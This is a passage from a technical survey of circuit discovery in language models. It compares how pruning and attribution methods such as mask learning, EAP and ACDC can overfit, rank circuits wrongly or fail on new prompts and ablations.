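| Acronyms | 87.7 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 33.1 |

The mask learner had the best circuits on two tasks and the worst on the other two. Its misranking rate on acronyms was only 6%, probably in part because some of its circuits agreed with the model far more often than others did, and pairs that differ this much are easier to rank.

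The mask learner's poor circuits may be due more to the experiment's limits than to mask learning itself. Geng and colleagues limited each search to 30 minutes and the mask learner to 300 updates on 100 prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning for 3,000 steps on GPT-2 small, with a learning rate 80 times higher. A longer search might have found better circuits, but it might also have fitted the score more closely and made misranking more common. We therefore can't tell from these results how well a fully optimized mask would do.

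The methods ranked in a different order on the InterpBench networks. The mask learner had the highest misranking rate with signals from other prompts, 16.2%, against 8.4% for ACDC, 7.2% for EAP and 2.5% for EAP-IG. But the average loss was only 0.12 points, or about three answers in 2,700.

On the four tasks with published circuits, the median loss across all methods was 0.67 points, which is two answers out of 300 on three of those tasks. With differences this small, some misrankings must come from chance, since Geng and colleagues measured KL and agreement on different sets of 100 prompts and set no minimum difference. Of the 5,316 pairs, 36 (again 0.7%) were misranked with a loss of five points or more. The overall rate of misranking was about three times as high for the circuits that searches found as for the edited ones, 18.0% against 5.7%, but the rate of losses of five points or more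 was the same. The higher overall rate therefore doesn't show that searches exploit the score. Circuits from one search method mostly have similar quality, and that alone makes them harder to rank.

Using a different score did not help much. On the same pairs, the logit difference misranked 16.4% and the difference in probability between right and wrong answers misranked 17.6%, close to the 18.0% for KL. Geng and colleagues also found that all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons across the three kinds of ablation, so agreement between scores does not guarantee a correct ranking.

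### Zero ablation and the mask learner

The mask learner's largest losses came with zero ablation. KL misranked 42.9% of its pairs, and the average loss was 11.8 points, compared with 1.4 to 4.1 points for the other three methods. The acronym task is probably responsible for much of this. KL misranked more than half of that task's pairs (226 of 435), and in one of those the better circuit had 66 points more agreement.

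This matters for DiscoGP, which searches under zero ablation, the method Yu and colleagues defend as the strictest test. Geng and colleagues did not test DiscoGP, and their agreement measure uses signals from other prompts. A supporter of zero ablation could therefore object that the results only show that two kinds of ablation disagree, and that the one using other prompts might be at fault. The InterpBench networks weaken this objection because their circuits are known. With signals from other prompts, KL gave an edited circuit a better score than the known one in at most 10% of comparisons in every network, and never when the edited circuit had much lower agreement. With zero ablation, KL favored the edited circuit in more than 70% of comparisons in two of the ten networks.

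### Restoring some of the original signals

Geng and colleagues blame context distortion, their term for the change in what a circuit's components compute when ablation alters their inputs. A circuit can then score well because it works well with the substitute signals, or score badly because one of its heads relies on a signal that the ablation removed.

To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs and put back some of the intact model's signals. The procedure for each pair was as follows:

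1. They listed the edges that at least one of the two circuits leaves out, and grouped them by the component that receives the signal.
2. They chose some of these groups at random and gave those components the signal from the intact model, on the same prompt, in place of the substitute.
3. They checked on the validation prompts whether KL now ranked the circuit with the higher original agreement first.
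4. If it did, they repeated the check on the test prompts with the same groups.

They tried ten random selections at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, a selection at the 5% level was enough, typically one that restored the inputs of a single component, with a median of 17 edges. The 96 cases included all 24 of the mask learner's.

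The result shows that small changes to the surrounding signals can reverse a ranking even when the circuits stay the same. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original errors, because each case had up to 50 attempts. If a random restoration reversed a ranking one time in ten, and the attempts were independent, at least one of 50 would succeed in 99.5% of cases. The check on the test prompts rules out restorations that fit the validation prompts by chance, but an arbitrary change that happens to favour one circuit would favour it on new prompts too.

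One could settle this by applying the same procedure to pairs that KL had ranked correctly and counting how often it made those rankings wrong. If it reversed them just as often, the rankings would be fragile. Geng and colleagues did not run matched random controls. They also chose the 100 cases from misrankings that persisted on both sets of prompts and cost at least half a point, so 96% is not an estimate for misrankings in general. They present restoration as a diagnosis and not as a better faithfulness score, because a restored signal may give the circuit information that it can't compute itself.

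### Agreement with the model and the mechanism

Geng and colleagues state that a circuit can match the model's answers, including its mistakes, without recovering its mechanism. This could happen with their indirect-object prompts, which all follow one template where the answer is the first name mentioned, as in the running example. A subnetwork that copies that name and ignores repetition would agree with GPT-2 small on almost every prompt, in both validation and testing.

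The InterpBench networks show the same limit, since circuits of the same size as the known one can agree with the network more often than it does. EAP-IG's circuits had higher average agreement than the known circuit on nine of the ten tasks, and the mask learner's did on five. In one network, the known circuit agreed on 97.8% of answers, EAP-IG's circuits on 100% and the mask learner's on 99.4%.

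These circuits are not necessarily imitations. InterpBench specifies its circuits as components, and Geng and colleagues had to include every outgoing edge of each component to reproduce the circuit's behaviour, which in the largest case turned 30 listed edges into 587. A search that can choose any 587 edges could keep the ones that matter and use the rest to bring the output closer to the full network's. It could also have found another route to the same answers. Neither agreement with the full network's output nor a comparison of sizes can distinguish these possibilities, even in networks where the mechanism is known. Distinguishing them requires comparing the edges themselves, as Bhaskar and colleagues did for the compiled programs, or using prompts on which the two routes would give different answers.

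## A trained model compared with its own pruned circuits

A more direct check is to run the same prompts through the intact model and the isolated circuit and see whether each component does the same thing in both. This is hard in GPT-2 small, where a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models whose parts are easier to interpret, and used mask learning to extract circuits from them (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). Drori (2026) trained similar models, extracted circuits in nearly the same way and compared them with the full models (*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*).

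### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream (each number in the stream's vector). Gao and colleagues make most weights zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step. They start with a dense network and lower the share of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. With so few connections, a model has less opportunity to spread one concept over many neurons and channels.

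Most of these models have eight layers, and all were trained on Python code. The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. They study 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task is to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, matching the one that opened it.

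### The pruning procedure

The granularity is very fine. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single residual channel that a layer reads from or writes to. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search learns a mask over nodes, as follows:

1. Each node gets a parameter between −1 and 1, and the circuit includes the node if its parameter is positive.
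2. The search replaces every other node's activation with its average over the pretraining data.
3. The loss is the cross-entropy on the correct answers (the average of −log of the probability that the circuit gives them) plus a penalty for each node kept.
4. The backward pass replaces the keep-or-drop step with a smooth curve, much like edge-popup's straight-through estimator.
5. After training, the program looks for the number of nodes at which the loss is exactly 0.15. A circuit with that loss gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.86.

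The loss depends on the correct answers, so, as with subnetwork probing, the search can lower it by finding a circuit that does the task better than the full model does.

The procedure also has two sources of flexibility outside the mask. Gao and colleagues found that pruned circuits were often badly calibrated, so they fit a scale and a shift to each circuit's final logits. They say it is unclear whether this is principled in general. They also tuned the search's settings separately for each combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs for each.

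Averaging over the pretraining data is a harder test than substituting signals from an altered prompt. For example, one task is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. If the original and altered prompts use the same variable name, the substituted signals still contain that name, and a circuit can leave out the part that copies it. Gao and colleagues found that this substitution made good scores much easier to reach but gave unsatisfying circuits.

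### Smaller circuits, and two tests on the intact model

At the same loss on the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Part of that difference may arise simply because a sparse network has fewer nonzero weights everywhere. But Drori counted nodes instead of edges and found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller.

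Gao and colleagues tested whether the circuit's nodes were necessary by ablating them and leaving the rest of the model intact. This severely damaged performance on the task, so the search had found nodes that the intact model needs for it. But a necessity test doesn't show that the circuit uses those nodes the way the model does.

Their other test is more informative. They spent about a day analyzing each of three circuits by hand. One circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested, which determines whether the model closes it with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares this average with a threshold. If this is the model's mechanism, a long list should dilute the average. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but in 200 tokens they give only 0.01, so the model should close a long nested list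 with one bracket instead of two. The unpruned model made this mistake, and its errors tracked the activation of the channel that stores the average. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also led the model to close a flat list with two brackets, as the circuit predicts.

The prediction is about how the intact model behaves on inputs that the search never used, so a circuit that only imitated the task would have had little chance of getting it right. The correct prediction is strong evidence that this circuit captures something real about the model. But Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits for their apparent simplicity and edited them by hand, removing redundant parts and rescaling two nodes to make up for the loss. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the circuits that the search returns by itself.

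Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, and that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test. They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because pushing a network into unusual states should hurt its performance far more often than it helps. That is reasonable for a circuit chosen without using the score, but a mask search tries thousands of ablations and keeps the ones that lower the loss, so it will find the rare cases that help.

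### Drori's replication

Drori did this work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic. The models have two layers and learned from 2 billion tokens of simple children's stories. One is dense, and in the three sparse ones between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights are nonzero. There are three tasks:

- **Pronouns.** After "when leo ran to the beach," the model should continue with "he", and after "when mia was at the park," with "she". The prompts use five male and five female names.
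- **Simplified indirect objects.** After "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the model should continue with "him", which refers to the first person.
- **Question marks.** The model has to end a short sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

The pruning closely follows Gao and colleagues, except that Drori used zero ablation for the rest of the project after finding that it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation.

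The circuits looked interpretable. In the simplified indirect-object circuit, one set of nodes distinguishes male from female names, an attention head attends mostly to the start of the sentence, and the node it writes to raises or lowers the logit of "him". But all these descriptions came from activations in the pruned model. The four lines of evidence below come from checking whether they also hold in the original model.

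### A task that the model doesn't do

Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". The search found a circuit for this task with about 30 nodes and a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to an accuracy above 95%. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

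The model has no mechanism for this task, because it never performs the task. It would still appear to have one by the standard used for ordinary circuits, which is a small set of nodes that gives the right answers. The loss was also computed over the whole vocabulary, so the circuit had to rank "is" or "when" above every other word, including the pronouns that the intact model would predict.

The supermask experiments had already shown that masks can produce skills in untrained networks, but this case is probably different. The model already represents whether a name is male or female, since it needs this to choose a pronoun, so the mask only has to keep some nodes that carry this information, connect them to outputs that happen to favour "is" in one case and "when" in the other, and ablate whatever favours other words. On this reading, the mask uses the extra 20 nodes to redirect a feature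 the model learned in training.

If so, a small circuit for the real pronoun task is still decent evidence that the model represents gender in those nodes, but much weaker evidence about how gender reaches the output, because the search can evidently build a route that the model doesn't use. A claim about the mechanism needs evidence of both.

The experiment doesn't rule out memorization, though. There are only ten names, so the search has to get ten yes/no answers right, which take at most ten bits to store. Choosing 30 nodes out of 10,000, a low estimate of the number of nodes in these sparse models, takes about 290 bits. A control that Drori didn't run would divide the names arbitrarily, for example by mapping Leo, Mia, Rita, Peter and Kim to "is" and the others to "when". Only two of the 252 ways to label five names "is" and five "when" follow gender. If arbitrary divisions needed many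 more nodes than 30, then the nonsense circuit would depend on the model's representation of gender. If they needed about 30, the mask would be storing the answer for each name separately.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, ran two related controls on a vision transformer that classifies images, using a pruning method adapted from Gao and colleagues. In the first control, the search had to find a circuit that assigns images of one class to an unrelated class, such as zebras to pizza. The circuits reached 92.9% accuracy on images not used in the search, with 19% of the model's nodes. In the second control, the labels were random, and accuracy on new images was 52.5%, about chance.

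The first result supports redirection, because the model can already recognize the images and the mask only has to connect them to the wrong output. The second is weaker evidence, because random labels have no pattern that could carry over to new images. Accuracy on those images would be at chance even if the mask had memorized every training image. The test with ten names would avoid this problem because the same names appear in every prompt.

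A search that minimizes the KL divergence from the full model can't be given a nonsense task, because its target is the full model's own output. The nonsense-task control therefore applies most directly to searches that use correct answers as the target, such as those by Gao and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues. But it also shows how freely a mask can reroute what a model has learned, and a KL search uses the same kind of mask, though with a stricter target.

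### The same components in both networks

Drori then compared individual components in the circuit and in the intact model on the same prompts. The table lists the four cases the post describes.

| Component | In the pruned circuit | In the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head 7 in layer 1, pronouns | Attends equally to all tokens | Attends strongly to the name |
| Node 1651 in layer 0, indirect objects | Negative on female names, about zero elsewhere | Positive on male names, about zero elsewhere |
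| Attention output node 244 in layer 1, indirect objects | At the last token, positive only if the first name is female | At the last token, does not depend on the first name |
| MLP output node 1455 in layer 1, question marks | Negative on questions, about zero elsewhere | At the last token, does not show whether the sentence is a question |

The attention head shows the difference between the pruned circuit and the full model most clearly. The pronoun circuit contains no query or key nodes, so its head gives every token the same weight. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. For example, in a seven-token prompt where the name has a value of 1 and the other tokens 0, equal attention passes on 0.14. If the intact head puts 90% of its attention on the name, it passes on 0.9. Both signals have the right sign, which is enough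 to choose between "he" and "she".

The pruned circuit includes the right head and the right information, but not the way the model selects that information. This matters outside the search prompts. Because the circuit attends equally to every token, it passes on half as much in a prompt twice as long, and if the sentence mentions a man and a woman, their values would roughly cancel. The intact head picks out one token, so it need not have either weakness. The bracket-counting circuit also averages over all tokens, but there the averaging was part of the model's mechanism, as the errors on long lists confirmed. A researcher who saw only the two pruned circuits could not tell which average was part of the model's mechanism.

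The other three cases vary in seriousness. Node 1651's activation is higher for male names than for female names in both networks, so it seems to have shifted down by a constant while still carrying the same information. Such shifts are expected when zero ablation removes the constant signals that other nodes normally supply. Someone reading the node's activations would describe it differently in the two networks, but later components could use it in much the same way.

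A shift can't explain nodes 244 and 1455. In the circuit, node 244 brings the gender of the first name to the last token and suppresses "him" accordingly. In the intact model, its activation at that token doesn't vary with the first name, so it can't be doing this. Perhaps other inputs to the node normally cancel the signal, and the search removed them. A commenter under Drori's post warns that in large networks generally, a search can ablate nodes that matter to the computation but whose effects cancel out in just the way needed for the right answer, and so produce almost any output with very few nodes. The commenter suggests random or adversarial ablations as a remedy, which the next section discusses.

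Drori also tried to check whether the circuits were complete by ablating each node in the model, ranking the nodes by how much the loss rose, and counting how many of the top 20 appeared in the circuit. Every circuit did poorly. Drori doesn't put much weight on this result, because many of the missing nodes had activations with no clear meaning and may only keep the signals within their usual range, as a constant offset would. This caution is reasonable, but it leaves open how to decide which nodes a circuit may omit.

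### Two rules that agree on the search prompts

The last comparison concerns behaviour on new prompts. For the simplified indirect-object task, Drori searched only on prompts in which the two people have opposite genders, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged". Two rules give the right answer on all of them:

- **Good rule:** choose the pronoun that matches the first name.
- **Bad rule:** choose the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

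The two rules disagree when both people have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, peter urged", the good rule gives "him" and the bad rule gives "her". The sparse model used for this test gave the correct pronoun a probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts, so it must rely mainly on something like the good rule.

Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting masks and data orderings, and kept the 77 circuits with a loss below 0.15. All of these perform about as well as the model on opposite-gender prompts. On same-gender prompts, many gave the correct pronoun a probability near 0, so they had found only the bad rule. The post shows these failures as a tall spike in a histogram but doesn't give their number. Searches that differed only in their random seeds produced circuits that behave in opposite ways on new prompts.

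This is the same choice as the one between {A} and {C} in the three-component example, but in a trained language model. The KL divergence might not have prevented the wrong choice here either. One could fairly blame the prompts instead of the search, since adding same-gender pairs would have exposed the bad rule. But Drori could design those prompts only because the two rules were easy to guess. On a less familiar task, a researcher may not know which alternatives the prompts fail to rule out.

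The bad rule may also be a small part of what the model does. If the model used only the good rule, the second person's gender shouldn't matter, yet the model's probability of the right answer falls from 0.89 to 0.81 when the genders match. A probability of 0.89 corresponds to a logit difference of 2.09 between the pronouns, and 0.81 to a difference of 1.45. If the two rules' effects on the logit difference add, the good rule would contribute about 1.77 and the bad rule 0.32, with the bad rule supporting the right answer on opposite-gender prompts and opposing it on same-gender ones. This is a rough illustration, because averages of probabilities don't convert exactly into logits, and same-gender sentences might be harder for some other reason.

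If the illustration is roughly right, the bad rule is present in the model but weak. A circuit that used only this rule would need a difference of about 1.8 to reach a loss of 0.15. That is nearly six times what the rule contributes in the intact model, so the search would need some way to amplify it.

### How layer normalization amplifies a small circuit

Transformers apply layer normalization to the residual stream before each layer and again before the final logits. This divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its size, so small and large vectors come out at about the same scale. Pruning makes the vector smaller by removing most of what the components add to the stream. Drori measured the vector before the last normalization and found that it was smaller in the pruned model, so the normalization enlarged what was left.

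Suppose the intact model's final vector has size 10 and a component of 1 in the direction that favours the right answer. After normalization, that component is 0.1. Suppose also that ablating everything outside a circuit reduces the component to 0.1 and the vector's size to 0.5. The normalized component is then 0.2, so the circuit favours the right answer twice as strongly as the model does, despite keeping only a tenth of the original component.

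To prevent this, Drori ran the original model on each batch of prompts, saved the sizes it divided by, and used them in the pruned model too. In the example, the circuit's component would then be 0.1 / 10, or 0.01. With the sizes frozen, the search needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss, so the small circuits had depended heavily on the amplification.

Freezing the normalization sizes had mixed effects on new prompts. Circuits from the larger model (3,072 channels) did better on same-gender prompts, but those from the smaller one (1,024 channels) did worse, which surprised Drori. Freezing therefore removes one way for a circuit to score better than its evidence warrants, but it doesn't ensure that the search finds the right rule. It may not remove the amplification entirely either, because the scale that Gao and colleagues fit to a circuit's logits could also enlarge a weak preference.

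Zhang found the same dependence in vision transformers. When Zhang froze the normalization in circuits that a search had fitted to the correct labels, accuracy fell by 22.6 points in the dense model and by 11.3 points in a model with 90% of its weights pruned. The circuits relied on rescaling to different degrees in the two models, so comparing their sizes could be misleading. This alone is unlikely to explain the 16-fold difference in the language models, but it could well affect the exact ratio.

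When the sizes were frozen during the search, average activations sometimes made a vector far larger than in the intact model, and dividing by the original size then produced numbers too large for the computer to handle. Nine searches ended with circuits that had no nodes. Zhang therefore divides by the original size or the current one, whichever is larger. Under this rule, a circuit can't gain from shrinking the vector, and an unusually large vector doesn't cause overflow.

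### How far these results reach

Drori presents the results as evidence against the pruning algorithm and says they have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. The evidence against the algorithm is also limited, because the work is a forum post about two-layer models and three simple tasks. The comparisons of individual components are selected examples, so they show that such changes happen but not how often.

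The choice of zero ablation matters most. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, which keeps the average signals that zeroing removes. Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task, where 10 were enough with zero ablation. The four failures therefore come from a setting that gave the search an easier target than the original one. A commenter who had run similar experiments reported generally finding smaller circuits with mean ablation, so zero ablation's advantage in circuit size may also depend on the models.

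The 100 searches are less independent than they look, because Drori tuned the search's settings once for each model and task and then used them for every run. Drori acknowledges that the tuning might have been lucky for the larger model and unlucky for the smaller one, which could explain why freezing the normalization helped in one and hurt in the other. The share of bad circuits might also be very different with other settings. Even so, the bad circuits met the loss threshold and were wrong about the model.

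Zhang's later experiments suggest that a more careful search can do better. Its circuits reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, replace the activations of removed nodes with averages, and limit the amplification from layer normalization. The circuits each cover the decision about one class of image and contain 15% of the dense model's nodes on average.

To test the circuits, Zhang removed 70% of the dense model's weights, which damaged its accuracy on some classes much more than on others. For each of 100 classes, Zhang then put back some of the removed weights from that class's circuit. This reversed 93% of the total damage, measured as the drop in the log-probability of the right class. Putting back the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from randomly chosen nodes reversed at most 42%. With a second pruning method, putting back weights from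 a class's own circuit reversed 81%.

The search never targeted this damage, so the result is good evidence that the masks found weights that each class particularly depends on. It doesn't show that the circuits compute their answers as the intact model does. A circuit could contain the right weights and still combine them differently once everything else is ablated, as the pronoun circuit did with its attention head. Zhang also found that when two searches ran on the same class, with the images in the same order, only about 65% of the nodes kept by either search were kept by both. Zhang therefore compares circuits by size, not by which nodes they contain.

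Another response is to restrict the search. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang et al., 2026) splits the weight matrices of ordinary trained models into sparse pieces, ranks the pieces by a gradient estimate of their effect on the task, and keeps the highest-ranked ones. It ranks the pieces on one set of prompts and measures sufficiency and necessity on another. The only choice left is how many pieces to keep, so the method has little room to assemble combinations that happen to work together under ablation. But like EAP, it can miss pieces that matter only in combination.

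Gao and colleagues compared learned masks with gradient ranking on their own models, and the masks found much smaller circuits at every target loss. Drori's results make that comparison harder to interpret, because mask learning can produce a smaller circuit either by finding a better set of nodes or by exploiting the ablation. Running both methods on the nonsense task would help separate these explanations. If gradient ranking needed far more nodes than mask learning there too, at least some of the masks' advantage would come from building circuits that the model doesn't have.

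## Testing a circuit on inputs and ablations it was not fitted to

Drori's same-gender prompts revealed flaws in circuits that had done well on every prompt the search used. Researchers have proposed several other tests, each of which changes the prompts, the ablation or the search sample and detects a different kind of overfitting. The table lists them roughly in order of how far they depart from the search conditions.

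| Test | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the same templates | A circuit that fits noise in the search prompts |
| A repeated search on resampled prompts | Edges that the search picked by chance |
| New types of prompt | Shortcuts that work only for the search templates |
| The worst prompts out of a large sample | Rare failures that an average hides |
| A different ablation | Reliance on one kind of substitute signal |
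| Random or hostile changes to the excluded parts | Reliance on the exact removal of everything else |

A failure on the later tests is harder to interpret, because the model itself may work differently under the new conditions.

### New prompts from the same templates

The least demanding test is to score the circuit on new prompts of the same kind, as MIB does with its private test set and Geng and colleagues do with their test prompts. A large drop means that the search fitted chance features of the prompts it used. An accuracy of 0.80 on 100 new prompts has a standard error of 0.04, so a drop from 0.85 to 0.80 could easily be chance, unlike a drop from 0.95 to 0.60.

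A shortcut that works for the templates, such as copying the first name, will still pass.

### Searching again on resampled prompts

A researcher can also repeat the search on a slightly different sample and check whether it returns the same edges. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for EAP and its variants on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were to identify indirect objects, make verbs agree with their subjects, and complete a date with a later year. For the main test, they drew 100 bootstrap samples, resampling the original prompts with replacement, and ran the whole search on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one.

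| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Answers that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| New dataset from the same source | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than new or reworded prompts did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording. Part of the reason may be that each search used fewer distinct prompts, since a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of them. The rows also don't cover the same tasks, since the paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement.

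The instability starts with the scores of single edges. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the exact effect of ablating an edge had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With EAP's gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the two are equal and the search averages over 100 prompts, each edge's score has a standard error of about 10%. The search will then rank two edges near the cut-off with true scores of 0.100 and 0.105 in the wrong order about 36% of the time.

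Many of these circuits also matched the model poorly. The circuits that Méloux and colleagues list for indirect objects in the instruction-tuned Llama model have 3 to 12 edges and disagree with the model on at least 69% of answers. Their instability is weak evidence that faithful circuits are unstable. But Edge Pruning's faithful circuits in GPT-2 small also varied, even when only the random seed changed.

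One response is to remove the unstable edges. Arad and colleagues describe a competition entry by Nikankin and colleagues, who noticed that some edges get a positive score on one sample and a negative score on another. Nikankin and colleagues resampled the search prompts many times and discarded edges whose sign was inconsistent. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores and chose the final set of edges by integer programming instead of greedily.

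The combined method did slightly better than the best version of EAP-IG on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, with a circuit-model distance of 0.02 against 0.03. It did worse on multiple-choice questions, with 0.08 against 0.05 in Qwen-2.5 and 0.45 against 0.13 in Llama-3.1. Arad and colleagues suggest that removing inconsistent edges may act as a regularizer, but they give no score for the filter alone, so its contribution is unknown.

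The filter can also remove real parts of the mechanism. Suppose an edge raises the margin of the right answer by 1 when the recipient's name comes first and lowers it by 1 when the giver's name comes first. If both orders are equally common, the edge's average effect is close to zero, and the sign of that average will flip from sample to sample. The filter drops the edge, although it matters on every prompt. Méloux and colleagues propose that future searches penalize edges whose scores vary a lot across prompts, which would drop this edge too.

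Another option is to estimate each edge's effect better. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces CEAP, a modification of EAP-IG, and reports that it substantially reduces the variation between samples.

Even a perfectly stable search may be wrong, because if every sample contains the same shortcut, a search biased toward shortcuts will return the same wrong circuit each time.

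### New types of prompt

Test prompts can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on them. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, built 32 variants of four tasks. Each variant requires the same kind of answer but changes the difficulty, wording or subject matter. For example, the indirect-object variants include sentences with three people instead of two, passive sentences, and sentences that use "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names.

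The experiment had three steps:

1. They ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts of each variant and kept the top 5% of edges.
2. They scored each circuit on 200 held-out prompts of its own variant and of comparable variants.
3. They counted a transfer as a failure if the borrowed circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than the noise in the test scores.

The tests covered GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out tasks that a model did badly. The table shows how many of the 136 pairs of variants transferred in both directions, in one, or in neither.

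| Task | Both | One | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, the model reads a text such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must output what box D contains. This task supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so it largely determines the totals. On indirect objects, the task used to find most of the circuits in this literature, only 3 of 21 pairs transferred in both directions.

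The clearest example comes from prompts that list eight objects in eight boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Edge overlap between circuits also fell with distance, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. All these prompts have the same wording, and a test on new questions about the first object would not have revealed the failure.

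A failed transfer can mean that the circuit is a shortcut, or that the model handles the two variants in different ways. Rai and colleagues favour the second explanation and cite earlier work that found several mechanisms for entity binding within one model. The transfer scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. In both cases, the circuit poorly predicts the model's behaviour on the other variant.

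Many transfers work in only one direction. In Llama-3.1, a circuit found mainly on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but a circuit found on sums of two did not work for three. If this pattern is common, searching on the harder variant gives a circuit that works on more variants.

These results come from EAP-IG, which doesn't optimize faithfulness directly, so poor transfer isn't limited to mask learning. The closest evidence on mask learning is the partial transfer between the two Edge Pruning circuits in CodeLlama-13B. Comparing both kinds of search on the same variants would show whether direct optimization makes transfer worse.

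### Different circuits that do the same thing

Searches on different prompts return different edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a simple copying task to test whether this means the model uses different mechanisms. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. They sorted the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data and ran ACDC separately on each band, plus a control with tokens from the whole range. They ran three searches per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

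The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. But the edges specific to one band also improved performance on the others, so these differences are not good evidence that the model has special machinery for rare words. A core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The three searches within each band also returned different edges, so some of the variation comes from the search itself.

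When either of two edges would suffice, a small difference in the prompts can determine which one ACDC keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the result phantom specialization. They also swapped internal activations between frequency bands and found them interchangeable. This is better evidence for a single mechanism than equal accuracy is.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task where one cue means "copy from the prompt" and another means "answer from memory", and used direct ablations to confirm that the two rules relied on different components. With the same tests, they then found circuits that differed in both their edges and their behaviour. On the copying task, they could reliably detect an accuracy advantage of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They could have missed smaller differences,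 as well as differences between token positions or between features inside one component.

In Rai and colleagues' results, the median edge overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, so overlap hardly predicted which circuits would work on each other's prompts. Only the seven pairs that failed in both directions had a lower median, 0.45. Comparing edge lists is therefore a poor substitute for running each circuit on the other's prompts.

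Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a transfer test can mislead if it keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, as many evaluations do. This adds many edges that the search had rejected, which can make almost any circuit seem to transfer. It inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

### The worst prompts

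All the scores so far are averages over prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which a circuit differs most from the model. They tested three published, hand-traced circuits for identifying indirect objects, completing a later year, and completing the documentation of a Python function. For each task they ran the circuit on all one million combinations of 1,000 prompts and 1,000 substitute prompts, then inspected those with the highest KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's.

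In their main experiment, any prompt could supply the substitute signals for any other. In the original datasets, the substitute signals for an indirect-object sentence came from a sentence with the same place and object but different names. They argue that the looser pairing is fair because the published explanation of the circuit doesn't mention places or objects. The looser pairing changed the average score substantially, before any search for bad cases.

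| Task | Average divergence, matched substitutes | Average divergence, any substitute | Highest divergence, any substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.59 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The indirect-object circuit failed on ordinary-looking prompts. For example, the full model completes "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to" with "Erica". When activations outside the circuit were replaced with those from a sentence about Mark, David and Paul, the circuit's top answer was "them". Matched substitute prompts made the average error much lower, but the worst cases were still about 15 standard deviations above that average. In those cases the circuit confidently predicted the giver's name or a name from the substitute prompt.

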